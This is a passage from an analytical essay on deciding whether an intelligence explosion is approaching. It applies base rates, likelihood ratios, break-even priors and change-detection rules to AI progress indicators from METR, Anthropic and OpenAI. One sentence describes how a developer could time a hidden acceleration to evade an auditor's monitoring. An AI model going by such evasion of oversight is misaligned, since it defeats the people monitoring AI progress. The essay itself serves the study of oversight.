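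The cab problem is a standard puzzle about base rates. In a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue, a cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. A witness says it was blue. The court tests the witness under similar conditions and finds that he identifies each color correctly 80% of the time. The usual solution is to multiply the prior odds of 15 to 85 by a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4, which gives a 41% probability that the cab was blue.

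The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objected in *Base Rates in Bayesian Inference* (1983) that this treats the witness's error rates as fixed, although signal detection theory implies that they change with his criterion, the strength of evidence he requires before saying "blue". Suppose that half the cabs in the court's test were blue. On the street, a witness who knows that most cabs are green will set a stricter criterion. His test accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.68. If he keeps that d′ and sets his criterion to be right as often as possible, he will call about 43% of blue cabs and 3% of green cabs blue. The likelihood ratio rises from 4 to about 14, and the probability that the cab was blue rises from 41% to 71%.

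The witness's eyesight is the same in both calculations. His answer of "blue" is now stronger evidence, but his answer of "green" is weaker, because he now misses more than half of the blue cabs.

There is good evidence that people do shift in this way. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), had people look for a target among overlapping objects, much as a baggage screener does. The observers missed about 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. If analysts had the same miss rates, an organization that tested them only on exercises with frequent targets would expect a hit rate of about 93% and get about 70%.

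For a one-off transition, nobody knows which way analysts will err. After decades without an intelligence explosion, they may expect nothing, as participants in Wolfe's experiment did when targets were rare. After a widely read warning, they may instead treat ambiguous results as signs of an explosion. The false-alarm rate is the only error rate we can count, but a rate from the quiet years before 2026 describes analysts who were not expecting an explosion, and it may be too low for analysts who now are.

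A fixed numerical rule avoids part of this, because its criterion doesn't change with anyone's expectations. But people still choose the data that go into it, and they may choose differently once they are worried.

### What forecasters would expect to see

Without comparable cases or a trusted simulation, an analyst can ask forecasters to estimate both rates for an indicator. Before the reading comes out, each forecaster estimates how probable a given reading would be if an intelligence explosion were approaching, and how probable it would be if progress only continued on trend. Dividing the first number by the second gives a likelihood ratio. The second number can be reasonable because the forecasters know something about the trend, but the first is a judgement about an event that nobody has seen. Forecasters who answer only after the reading is known are likely to give it a high probability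 under whichever scenario they already believed.

The reaction to METR's November report shows how much the second number matters. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores on a broad index of benchmarks had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

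If the 95% interval captures all the uncertainty and the errors are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, a reading of 1.9 is about 30 times as probable when the true speed-up is 2 times as when it is 1.25 times. But METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. If we assume that wider range has about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6.

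The wider range seems more sensible. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary, reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices and was 1.4 when it included every developer's models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a ratio of 30 would only favor a larger speed-up over a smaller one, and it would not be the ratio for an explosion, because a twofold speed-up could still fade.

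#### Anthropic's 26%

In September, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" is the fourth level on a scale from 0, for no AI involvement, to 5, for full autonomy. At that level, the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

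Steady progress can produce a rise as sudden as 1% to 26% in six months. Suppose that the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve, and that Claude can lead every task below a certain threshold. If the threshold rises at a constant pace, the share of tasks Claude can lead hardly moves for years, climbs rapidly as the threshold passes through the middle of the curve, and then levels off. Going from 1% to 26% means the threshold rose by about 1.7 standard deviations. At that pace, the share would have been about 0.003% in August 2025 and would reach about 85% in February 2027. Two readings aren't enough to tell this steady climb from an accelerating one.

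Someone might have thought in February that such a share by August was 50% likely if the trend continued and 80% likely if an explosion was approaching. Seeing that share should then multiply their odds that an explosion is approaching by 1.6, which would raise a prior of 5% to about 8%. The 50% and 80% are invented, but a much larger ratio is hard to justify.

The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup was probably larger, since AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work. However, Anthropic built the measure from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk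 of using AI to judge AI's work. If a newer model attributes more of the work to AI than an older one did, part of the rise could come from the change of model.

Staff impressions are even harder to use. According to The Indian Express, METR found that Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's overall pace had only about doubled. Either the employees overestimated their gains, or delays elsewhere, such as waiting for computing power, offset most of them. Both explanations are plausible even if no explosion is under way.

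#### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research work while people direct it, including jobs that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The company had set this goal a year earlier, with a deadline of September 2026.

A company that sets such a deadline presumably expects to meet it if its current progress continues, so meeting it should change the odds very little. Missing it by a wide margin would have been more informative. OpenAI also wrote the definition, chose the measurements and decided that it had passed, so it might have announced success on a weaker performance.

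The definition leaves a lot of room for this because it doesn't include a minimum success rate. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* notes that when OpenAI made the claim, tasks of only four to eight hours still needed human intervention more than half the time.

In a more detailed update, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates to November 18, OpenAI estimates that agents' unaided success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The company warned that some of the improvement may reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to give the agents.

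That effect could be large. In the same update, agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. If researchers had at first delegated only the coding and later made monitoring 40% of what they delegated, the average success rate would have risen from 25% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. Researchers surely did not change their habits that neatly, and the agents probably did improve. But a doubled success rate is quite probable if the existing trend simply continues, which limits its value as a warning.

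OpenAI's measure of results moved much less than its measures of activity, such as the use of agents. According to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's best models had gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimated for the field since late 2024. OpenAI had written in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with such activity figures.

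The most useful item in the update may be one that received less attention. Infobae reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. A handful of recollections is weak evidence, but an indicator is worth watching if it would be surprising given the current trend. A model that writes more of the code would fit that trend, while one that regularly produced the main ideas behind its successor would be hard to explain that way.

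#### Economic statistics

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were about to cause runaway economic growth, economic statistics should show trends such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. He looked for these trends and concluded that runaway growth was not near.

His tests are valuable because anyone can check them and no AI company controls the data. But some of the signs can appear for ordinary reasons. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s and slowed again about a decade later, and no singularity followed, so an alarm based on faster productivity growth alone would have been false.

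The tests offer even less reassurance about an intelligence explosion. AI research could speed up tenfold inside a few companies before the national accounts showed anything. Suppose the statistics would have a 10% chance of showing the change in the first year of an explosion, and a 5% chance of showing something similar in an ordinary year. Unchanged statistics would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, and would lower a 5% prior to about 4.75%. Nordhaus was testing for a transformation of the whole economy, for which the hit rate should be much higher.

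#### The alarm that nobody has agreed on

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people misunderstand what a fire alarm is for. Smoke is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm, but people in a room filling with smoke may stay seated if nobody else moves. An alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He claimed that nothing will play this role for artificial general intelligence, and that experts will still disagree about how close it is until very shortly before it arrives.

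If he is right, the absence of an agreed alarm is about as probable when the event is close as when it is decades away, so its likelihood ratio is about 1 (the bottom row of the table at the start of this section). People who feel reassured by the lack of expert agreement are acting as if expert agreement had a high hit rate. The lack of agreement is also no evidence that the event is near.

Since he wrote, at least one company has published something like an alarm. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes that threshold as observed or expected progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thinks the published evidence shows that Anthropic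 has already met it.

In a separate review of the company's August risk report, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version of that report understated the acceleration. If METR is right, a threshold written in advance by the company with the best data did not produce a warning on time, which would be a miss for the doubling. Doublings can happen more than once, at different companies, so auditors could begin to estimate a hit rate for them by recording when each company crossed such a threshold and when it said so. The hit rate for an explosion would still be unknown.

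## Deciding whether to act when the base rate is disputed

Nobody can measure the prior or the hit rate for an intelligence explosion, but a government that hears an alarm still has to decide whether to respond. The government can often decide without settling on a prior, by working out which priors would change its decision. If people's priors all lead to the same choice, they don't need to agree on a number.

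Solving the expected-cost criterion for the prior odds, instead of for the likelihood ratio, gives

break-even prior odds = (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ÷ likelihood ratio

The break-even prior is the prior above which acting is better than not acting. Suppose that a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and that the detector is as accurate as the drug test. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 19, so the break-even odds are 1 to 950, a prior of about 0.1%. If the detector stays silent, the likelihood ratio is the miss rate divided by the rate of correct silence, which is 5/95, or 1/19. The break-even odds are then 19 to 50, a prior of 27.5%. Someone with a prior below 0.1% should do nothing even if the alarm sounds, and someone with a prior above 27.5% should act even if it doesn't. Everyone in between should act only if the alarm sounds.

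The worried forecaster put the probability of an explosion by the end of 2028 at 10%, and the sceptic put it at 0.1%. With these costs, the worried forecaster should follow the detector, acting on an alarm and standing down without one, while the sceptic should just barely ignore it. If a miss were 53 times as costly instead of 50, both should follow it. Neither could claim to know the costs that precisely, so they have little reason to disagree about whether to act, although their priors differ a hundredfold.

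### How wide the agreement can be

Doctors use the same pair of thresholds. Pauker and Kassirer derived them in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) for a doctor who can treat a patient, withhold treatment or test first. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues include a tuberculosis example in their review, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (2023). Researchers gave doctors hypothetical patients with HIV and varied the probability that each had tuberculosis. For unstable hospital patients, the doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of 3.4% when no further test was available. When a rapid genetic test is available, a doctor should test and follow the result if the probability is between 0.08% and 23%. Two doctors' estimates could differ by a factor of 200 and still both fall within that range, in which case both doctors should order the test.

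Dividing the odds at the top of such a range by the odds at the bottom cancels the costs. What remains is the likelihood ratio of an alarm divided by that of silence, which is 361 for the drug test. The costs therefore determine where the range lies, and the detector determines how wide it is. A likelihood ratio of 2 makes it much narrower, but how much depends on the hit rate and false-alarm rate behind the ratio:

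| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Act on an alarm above | Act despite silence above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.1% | 27.5% |
| 67% | 33% | 2 | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 5% | 2 | 1.0% | 2.1% |

The bottom row uses the rates suggested earlier for economic statistics in the first year of an explosion. The absence of a warning from such a detector is almost no evidence against an explosion, so two people whose priors differ by little more than a factor of two may disagree about what to do.

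The cost of monitoring narrows the range further. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* includes this cost in the formulas for both thresholds. If running the detector costs a tenth as much as a needless response, the range in the top row shrinks to 0.3–25%. The range in the bottom row disappears, so that detector is not worth using at any prior.

Suppose a detector gives false alarms in 5% of quiet periods, and missing the transition is 50 times as bad as acting on a false alarm. An alarm can then multiply the odds of a transition by at most 20, so anyone whose prior is below 0.1% can ignore it, however sensitive its designers say the detector is. The prior above which someone should act even without an alarm is harder to limit, because it depends on the hit rate, which is unknown for a one-off transition. It could be anywhere from 2%, if the detector is useless, to nearly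 100%, if it almost never misses.

The AI indicators discussed earlier are weak, with likelihood ratios closer to 1.6 than to 19. At a ratio of 1.6, an alarm lowers the break-even prior only from 2% to 1.2%. The quiet-year estimates for the next ten years range from 2.6% to 12.5%, so they all exceed the break-even prior even without an alarm. Someone who accepts those estimates and the 50-to-1 costs should already be taking the precaution, and the indicator doesn't change that decision.

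### Disagreement about the costs

People also disagree about how bad each kind of mistake would be. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculated thresholds for treating one hard-to-diagnose form of tuberculosis are around a 2% or 3% chance of disease, whereas most doctors say they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. A 50% threshold implies that treating a healthy person is as bad as leaving a sick one untreated, which is hard to believe of a disease that is often fatal. The doctors seem to have given extra weight to harm they would cause themselves. When researchers in Rwanda added financial cost and regret to their calculation, the threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9%. An official who expects more blame for a needless pause in AI research than for a missed warning may be making a similar judgement without saying so.

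Scurich and colleagues note that an analyst can avoid stating how bad each kind of error is by fixing one of the error rates in advance. Fixing the rate still implies a judgment about how bad one error is relative to the other. For a detector with a d′ of 1, their formula for the best criterion implies that a fixed false-alarm rate of 5% is right for someone with a prior of 2% only if a miss is about 16 times as bad as a false alarm. With a prior of 0.2%, a miss must be about 160 times as bad.

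Regulators already use break-even calculations when they lack a key estimate. The US budget office, quoted in the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), tells agencies that can't put a value on all of a rule's effects to ask how small the unmeasured benefits could be before the rule stopped being worthwhile. Security analysts do the same with the probability of an attack, as IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* explains. They calculate the lowest probability at which a measure pays for itself, then leave officials to judge whether the true threat is higher. In the lexicon's example, a policy had to make attacks a hundred times less likely to cover its costs, and officials rejected it because they doubted that it could. A break-even prior for an AI alarm likewise depends on how much good the response would do.

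### Leaving the prior to someone else

In forensic science, different people assess the evidence and the prior. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes a standard approach, intended for nearly sixty European laboratories, in which experts express the value of evidence as a likelihood ratio. The institute has worked this way since 2010. For England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026) tells experts to compare the prosecution's and defence's claims and report how much more probable the findings would be if one were true than if the other were. The judge or jury, who have heard the other evidence, decide whether a claim is true.

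An auditor of AI companies could do the same by publishing a likelihood ratio and leaving each government to apply its own prior and costs. Several of the Regulator's rules would also suit this work. Before examining anything, the expert estimates how probable each possible finding would be under each claim. If the ratio would be close to 1 whatever the finding, the expert tells the client that the examination may not help. A government could require the same exercise before paying for a monitoring system.

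The Regulator also warns that the ratio tends to be largest when the alternative claim simply denies the prosecution's claim. An AI auditor could produce a huge ratio by comparing "an explosion is approaching" with "AI isn't helping researchers at all", because almost any sign of acceleration would be unlikely if the second claim were true. The relevant alternative is a large but temporary gain.

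The rules on precision are harder to satisfy. An expert with good data reports a ratio to two significant figures, and one with limited data gives only its order of magnitude. An expert relying on experience alone must describe the strength of the evidence in words and say what that judgment is based on. An alarm for an explosion would belong to the last group. The Regulator considers it illogical to turn such words back into a number, and without a number nobody can calculate a break-even prior. An auditor could openly break this rule and give a range. A ratio between 1 and 4, for instance, would put the break-even prior between 2% and 0.5% at the 50-to-1 costs. But that range would be the auditor's opinion, and a government that distrusted it would have to form its own.

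### Reverse-Bayes analysis

Reverse-Bayes analysis means calculating backwards from a conclusion to the prior it requires. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1950 book by I. J. Good, who considered an extrasensory perception experiment in which someone guesses random digits from 0 to 9. If the ability makes every guess correct, a run of n correct guesses has a likelihood ratio of 10ⁿ in favour of the ability. After three correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds were below 1 in 1,000 can still think the ability probably doesn't exist. After 20, a doubter would have to defend prior odds below 1 in 10²⁰.

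The experiment can be imaginary. Suppose a sceptic says that two independent alarms, each with a likelihood ratio of 19, wouldn't justify a response to an intelligence explosion but that a third would. If failing to respond to a real explosion is 50 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, the sceptic's prior must lie between about 1 in 340,000 and 1 in 18,000. The sceptic may never have thought of a number, but can now be asked why the quiet-year estimates are hundreds of times too high.

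Held and colleagues apply the method to estimates as well as to yes-or-no questions. A large trial found that steroids cut the odds of death among hospital patients with Covid-19 by about 41%. A sceptic could remain unconvinced only with good outside evidence that reductions above about 16% were unlikely. Adding six smaller trials lowered that threshold from 16% to 12%, which made doubt harder to sustain.

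The same formula works roughly for METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. If we take its 95% interval at face value, a sceptic who doubts there was any acceleration would need to have been confident beforehand that the pace wouldn't change by more than about 16%. With the wider uncertainty considered earlier, a 95% interval would include the possibility of no acceleration, and the sceptic would need no special prior.

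Some statisticians object that people can use the method to cheat, by choosing whichever prior produces the conclusion they want. Held and colleagues answer that the prior must then hold up against outside evidence. This answer works well for steroids, which doctors have studied in other trials, but less well for an intelligence explosion, where the outside evidence consists of the disputed reference classes and forecasts.

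Another test, for findings with no relevant precedent, uses only the finding itself. To pass, the finding must be strong enough to contradict the sceptical prior that would make it non-significant. At the usual 5% level, this requires a p-value of at most 0.013, or 0.0056 in a stricter version. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.) The test could help establish that AI research has accelerated, but it can't show that an explosion will follow.

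### Acting on a range of priors

A government might decide that the experts' priors are all reasonable and refuse to choose among them. This approach, called imprecise probability, uses a set of priors instead of a single one. If every prior in the set leads to the same decision, the government can make that decision. This happens whenever the whole set lies within the range where the detector's result determines whether to act. If acting is the better choice under some priors but not others, the government needs another rule.

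One option is minimax, which means choosing the action whose worst expected loss across the set of disputed probabilities is smallest. Suppose that, after an alarm, the estimated probabilities of the event run from 0% to 3%, and that a needless response is a loss of 1 and a miss is a loss of 50. The expected loss from acting is at most 1. The expected loss from waiting is as high as 3% of 50, or 1.5, so minimax favors acting. With these losses, it favors acting whenever the highest probability in the set is more than about 2%, however low the others are, so the most worried expert effectively makes the decision.

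Minimax regret is less one-sided. It measures how far each action falls short of the best one under each probability, then picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. At these costs, it favors acting when the midpoint between the lowest and highest probabilities is above 2%. In the example the midpoint is 1.5%, so the rule favors waiting. But it still ignores every estimate between the extremes, and adding one expert at 10% would reverse the decision.

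Both rules also give a strange result for someone who claims to know nothing about the base rate and so uses the whole range from 0 to 1. They favor acting whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm, and no evidence can change this, because applying Bayes' rule to the whole range gives the whole range again.

### An alarm that never stops

If a miss would be harmful enough, the same thing can happen with a single prior. Suppose someone thinks an uncontrolled explosion could end civilization and treats a miss as a million times worse than a false alarm. The break-even prior falls to about 1 in 19 million for acting on an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19, and to 0.002% for acting despite silence. The sceptic with a prior of 0.1% should then act whether or not the alarm sounds. Silence would justify standing down only if the detector missed fewer than about one real event in a thousand,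 and nobody could verify that without thousands of events. If the harm from a miss is treated as unlimited, any prior above zero justifies a permanent response.

Doctors sometimes act this way. For unstable patients who may have tuberculosis meningitis, the study described by de Rooij and colleagues put every threshold at 0%, so a doctor should treat them without waiting for a test. This is reasonable for one patient, whose treatment is limited in cost and duration, but a permanent policy is harder to justify. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart calculate that the United States increased domestic security spending by more than a trillion dollars in the decade after the September 11 attacks. They consider the increase excessive and blame officials for focusing on worst cases and neglecting their probability.

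Unlimited stakes can also justify opposite policies. A pause in AI research might have a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe and a tiny chance of causing one by letting a reckless competitor take the lead. If both losses are infinite, comparing expected values gives no reason to choose either policy.

One reply is that the stakes are limited, because missing a real warning is only as bad as the harm that a response would have prevented. If an explosion is a million times as bad as a needless response, but a response has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting it, then missing the warning is 100 times as bad as responding needlessly. However, that chance may be as hard to estimate as the prior.

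Governments can also match the response to the evidence. The table applies the likelihood ratio of 19 to three measures that Chan and colleagues suggested, with invented costs:

| Response | Cost of a miss, if a needless response costs 1 | Act on an alarm above | Act despite silence above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized reporting | 500 | 0.01% | 3.7% |
| Speed limit on AI progress | 50 | 0.1% | 27.5% |
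| Pause in specific research | 5 | 1.0% | 79% |

Someone with a prior of 10% would keep the reporting in place permanently and use the other two measures only during an alarm. The sceptic at 0.1% would use only reporting, and only during an alarm. Someone who is always concerned therefore needn't support a permanent pause. With weaker detectors, though, the ranges of priors for which a measure is worth using only during an alarm shrink, and most measures become worth using either always or never.

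The most useful reply is that false alarms make people less likely to respond to later alarms. Suppose that each false alarm makes people 10% less likely to respond to the next alarm, and that there is a 20% chance of a real event later. A false alarm then does 2% as much expected harm as a miss (10% of 20%), on top of its direct harm. Because this added harm grows in proportion to the harm of a miss, a miss can never be more than 50 times as bad as a false alarm, even if an explosion would be a million times as bad as a needless response. The thresholds return to about 0.1% and 27.5%, so someone with a prior of 10% should stand down when the detector is silent.

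The 10% is invented, and people might keep responding if the law required them to. The reply also fails for anyone who thinks the danger is concentrated in the next few years, since they expect little need for public trust afterwards. When the stakes are very large, they should act despite silence if an explosion now is roughly twice as likely as one later.

### Outcomes missing from the table

All these calculations assume a complete list of possible outcomes and an estimate of how bad each would be. Bordley (1993), in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events*, says analysts usually ignore surprises because they assume every decision would turn out equally well if something unforeseen happened. He thinks this assumption is often wrong, because a surprise may closely resemble an outcome on the list. For example, AI might not speed up research much, but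 a sudden advance in its ability to attack computer networks might still call for many of the same precautions as an intelligence explosion.

Bordley proposes valuing each decision under a surprise at its average value across the listed outcomes that the surprise resembles. Suppose an analyst gives 1% to an explosion, 89% to ordinary progress and 10% to a surprise that resembles both equally. Ignoring surprises gives an explosion a probability of 1 in 90, or 1.1%. Bordley's method assigns half of the 10% to the explosion, for a total of 6%. At the 50-to-1 loss ratio, acting without an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of an explosion is above 2%, so Bordley's method changes the decision to acting.

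The result depends on how the analyst lists the outcomes. If the analyst splits "ordinary progress" into steady growth and a temporary gain, and the surprise resembles all three outcomes equally, the explosion gets only a third of the 10% and its total falls to 4.3%, even though nothing about AI has changed.

Bordley also argues that someone worried about surprises may reasonably refuse to bet either for or against an event. The argument that incoherent beliefs lead to guaranteed losses assumes that people will accept the bets, so it doesn't apply to someone who refuses them. This gives some support to using a range of probabilities. But a government can't decline both sides, since doing nothing is one of its two options.

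The losses from a miss and a false alarm may also change with the probability of the event. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes cases in which they do from cases in which they don't. They probably do for an intelligence explosion, because very rapid progress would make an explosion more likely and leave less time to respond. If an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 19 sounds so late that a response is only a tenth as likely to work, the loss from a miss falls from 50 times the loss from a false alarm to five times, and the break-even prior rises from 0.1% to 1%.

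## Setting an alarm by its waiting time instead of a base rate

An accurate alarm may still be worth very little if it sounds late. The break-even calculations assume the alarm has already sounded or stayed silent, but someone monitoring AI progress keeps getting new readings and has to decide after each one whether to raise an alarm or wait for more evidence. Waiting lowers the risk of a false alarm but leaves less time to respond. Quickest change detection is the statistical study of this trade-off, and two of its three classic rules work without a base rate.

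In the standard problem, a single series of readings changes at most once, at an unknown time. Two waiting times measure how good a rule for raising an alarm is. The mean time to false alarm is how long the rule runs, on average, before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time between the change and the alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, list uses that range from factory quality control to spotting the start of an epidemic.

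The mean time to false alarm suits one-off transitions because analysts can estimate it from quiet periods alone. It also doesn't depend on the warning window, since a false-alarm rate of 5% a month always means an average of 20 months to the first false alarm.

### A reading every month

Suppose an auditor publishes a monthly figure for the pace of AI progress. In quiet times the figure follows a bell curve, and we measure each reading in standard deviations from the quiet average. The change we want to detect raises the average by one standard deviation. A single reading of 1 is weak evidence of the change, since 16% of quiet months are at least that high.

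The simplest rule, which Walter Shewhart devised for factories, raises an alarm when a single reading crosses a limit. For one false alarm in ten years, the limit has to be about 2.4. After the change, only 8% of readings cross it, so the delay averages 12 months. For one false alarm in a hundred years, the limit is about 3.1 and the average delay is 62 months.

Shewhart's rule is slow because it ignores earlier readings. Better rules accumulate the likelihood ratio of each reading, which is its probability density after the change divided by its density before the change. In this example, a reading of x has a likelihood ratio of e^(x − 0.5), so a reading of 2 favors a change by about 4.5 to 1, a reading of 0.5 favors neither side, and any lower reading counts against a change.

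### Three ways to accumulate the evidence

Albert Shiryaev's rule applies Bayes' rule every month to update the probability that a change has happened. It requires a constant monthly hazard rate, h, for the change. If last month's probability was p, the analyst first raises it to p + (1 − p)h, to allow for a change this month, and then updates it on the new reading. The alarm sounds when the probability passes a chosen level, such as 95%.

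The Shiryaev–Roberts rule drops the hazard. It keeps a running score, R, which starts at zero:

new R = (1 + old R) × likelihood ratio

R adds up the evidence for every possible starting month, and the 1 accounts for the possibility that the change began this month. Dividing the odds in Shiryaev's rule by the hazard h gives a number that approaches R as h goes to zero, so for a small hazard the odds that the change has happened are roughly h × R.

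The cumulative-sum rule, or CuSum, comes from E. S. Page, who proposed it in 1954. It also needs no hazard, and its score, W, starts at zero:

new W = the larger of 0 and (old W + logarithm of the likelihood ratio)

In our example the logarithm is x − 0.5. It averages −0.5 before the change and +0.5 afterwards, so W stays near zero until the change and then climbs. W measures the evidence for whichever starting month fits the readings best.

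The table follows all three rules through nine invented readings, with a hazard of 2% a year for Shiryaev's rule:

| Month | Reading | Likelihood ratio | Shiryaev probability | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.41 | 0.07% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.22 | 0.3% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −1.1 | 0.20 | 0.09% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.23 | 0.6% | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.35 | 1.0% | 6.0 | 1.1 |
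| 6 | 2.1 | 4.95 | 5.5% | 35 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 5.2% | 32 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.00 | 14% | 100 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 2.01 | 26% | 203 | 4.4 |

For one false alarm in ten years, the threshold is about 67 for R and about 3.0 for W, so both alarms sound in month 8. Someone who believes in the 2% hazard would still see an 86% chance then that nothing had changed.

### What each rule does best

The optimality proofs apply to independent readings whose distributions before and after the change are both known. If the assumed hazard is correct, Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average delay of any rule with the same probability of a false alarm.

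The other two rules don't use a hazard, so their proofs hold the mean time to false alarm fixed instead. Gary Lorden judged rules by their worst-case delay, when the change comes at the worst moment after the most misleading readings. He showed that CuSum approaches the best possible result as false alarms become rare, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal at any false-alarm level.

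Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, proved that the Shiryaev–Roberts rule has the smallest total delay, summed over every possible time the change could start. It also has the shortest average delay if the analyst restarts it after each false alarm and the change arrives only after a great many of them. These conditions fit fairly well when someone is watching for an event that may be decades away. According to *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009), CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts should each perform better on the measure for which it is optimal.

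According to a later result by Moustakides, which Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe, Lorden's worst case is the one to plan for if an opponent can see the readings and time the change accordingly. An AI company would be in that position if it wanted to hide an acceleration and knew that the auditor's recent figures had been low.

### How long the delay is

When false alarms are rare, the same approximation holds for CuSum and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule:

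detection delay ≈ ln(mean time to false alarm) ÷ information per reading

The information per reading is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio after the change, which is 0.5 here. For one false alarm every ten years, or 120 months, ln(120) is about 4.8, and dividing by 0.5 gives a delay of about 10 months. For one every hundred years, or 1,200 months, the delay is about 14 months. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds less than five months to the delay.

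The formula comes from setting CuSum's threshold at the logarithm of the desired waiting time. This guarantees at least that waiting time, but in practice it gives much more. A threshold of 4.8 produces a false alarm about every 63 years instead of every ten. Lowering the threshold until false alarms really do come every ten years shortens the delay, as a closer approximation shows:

| Mean time to false alarm | Shewhart's rule | CuSum, first-order formula | CuSum, closer approximation |
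|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 100 years | 62 months | 14 months | 11 months |

Even the shorter delays are long compared with the pace of AI progress. METR's time horizon has doubled roughly every four months since 2023, and at that rate it grows nearly threefold in 6 months, almost sixfold in 10 and elevenfold in 14. In Chan and colleagues' illustrative figures, the pace of progress rises from double to ten times its starting level in seven or eight months, so an alarm that took 10 months to confirm the doubling would come after the tenfold increase.

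Large changes are easier to detect, however, because information grows with the square of the shift. A shift of two standard deviations carries four times as much information per reading as a shift of one, so the formula gives a delay of under three months if we allow one false alarm in ten years. The tenfold increase might therefore set off the alarm before the evidence for the doubling had built up. At the same false-alarm rate, a shift of half a standard deviation would take about 38 months to detect. In one of Veeravalli and Banerjee's simulations, the average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a plot, and detection takes about 500 readings.

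More frequent readings help only if each one adds independent information. Publishing the same company's benchmark scores daily instead of monthly would not make the delay thirty times shorter.

### The break that Epoch dated to April 2024

We can try this on real data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, and of the 5,000 breakpoint dates it tried, April 8, 2024 fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it.

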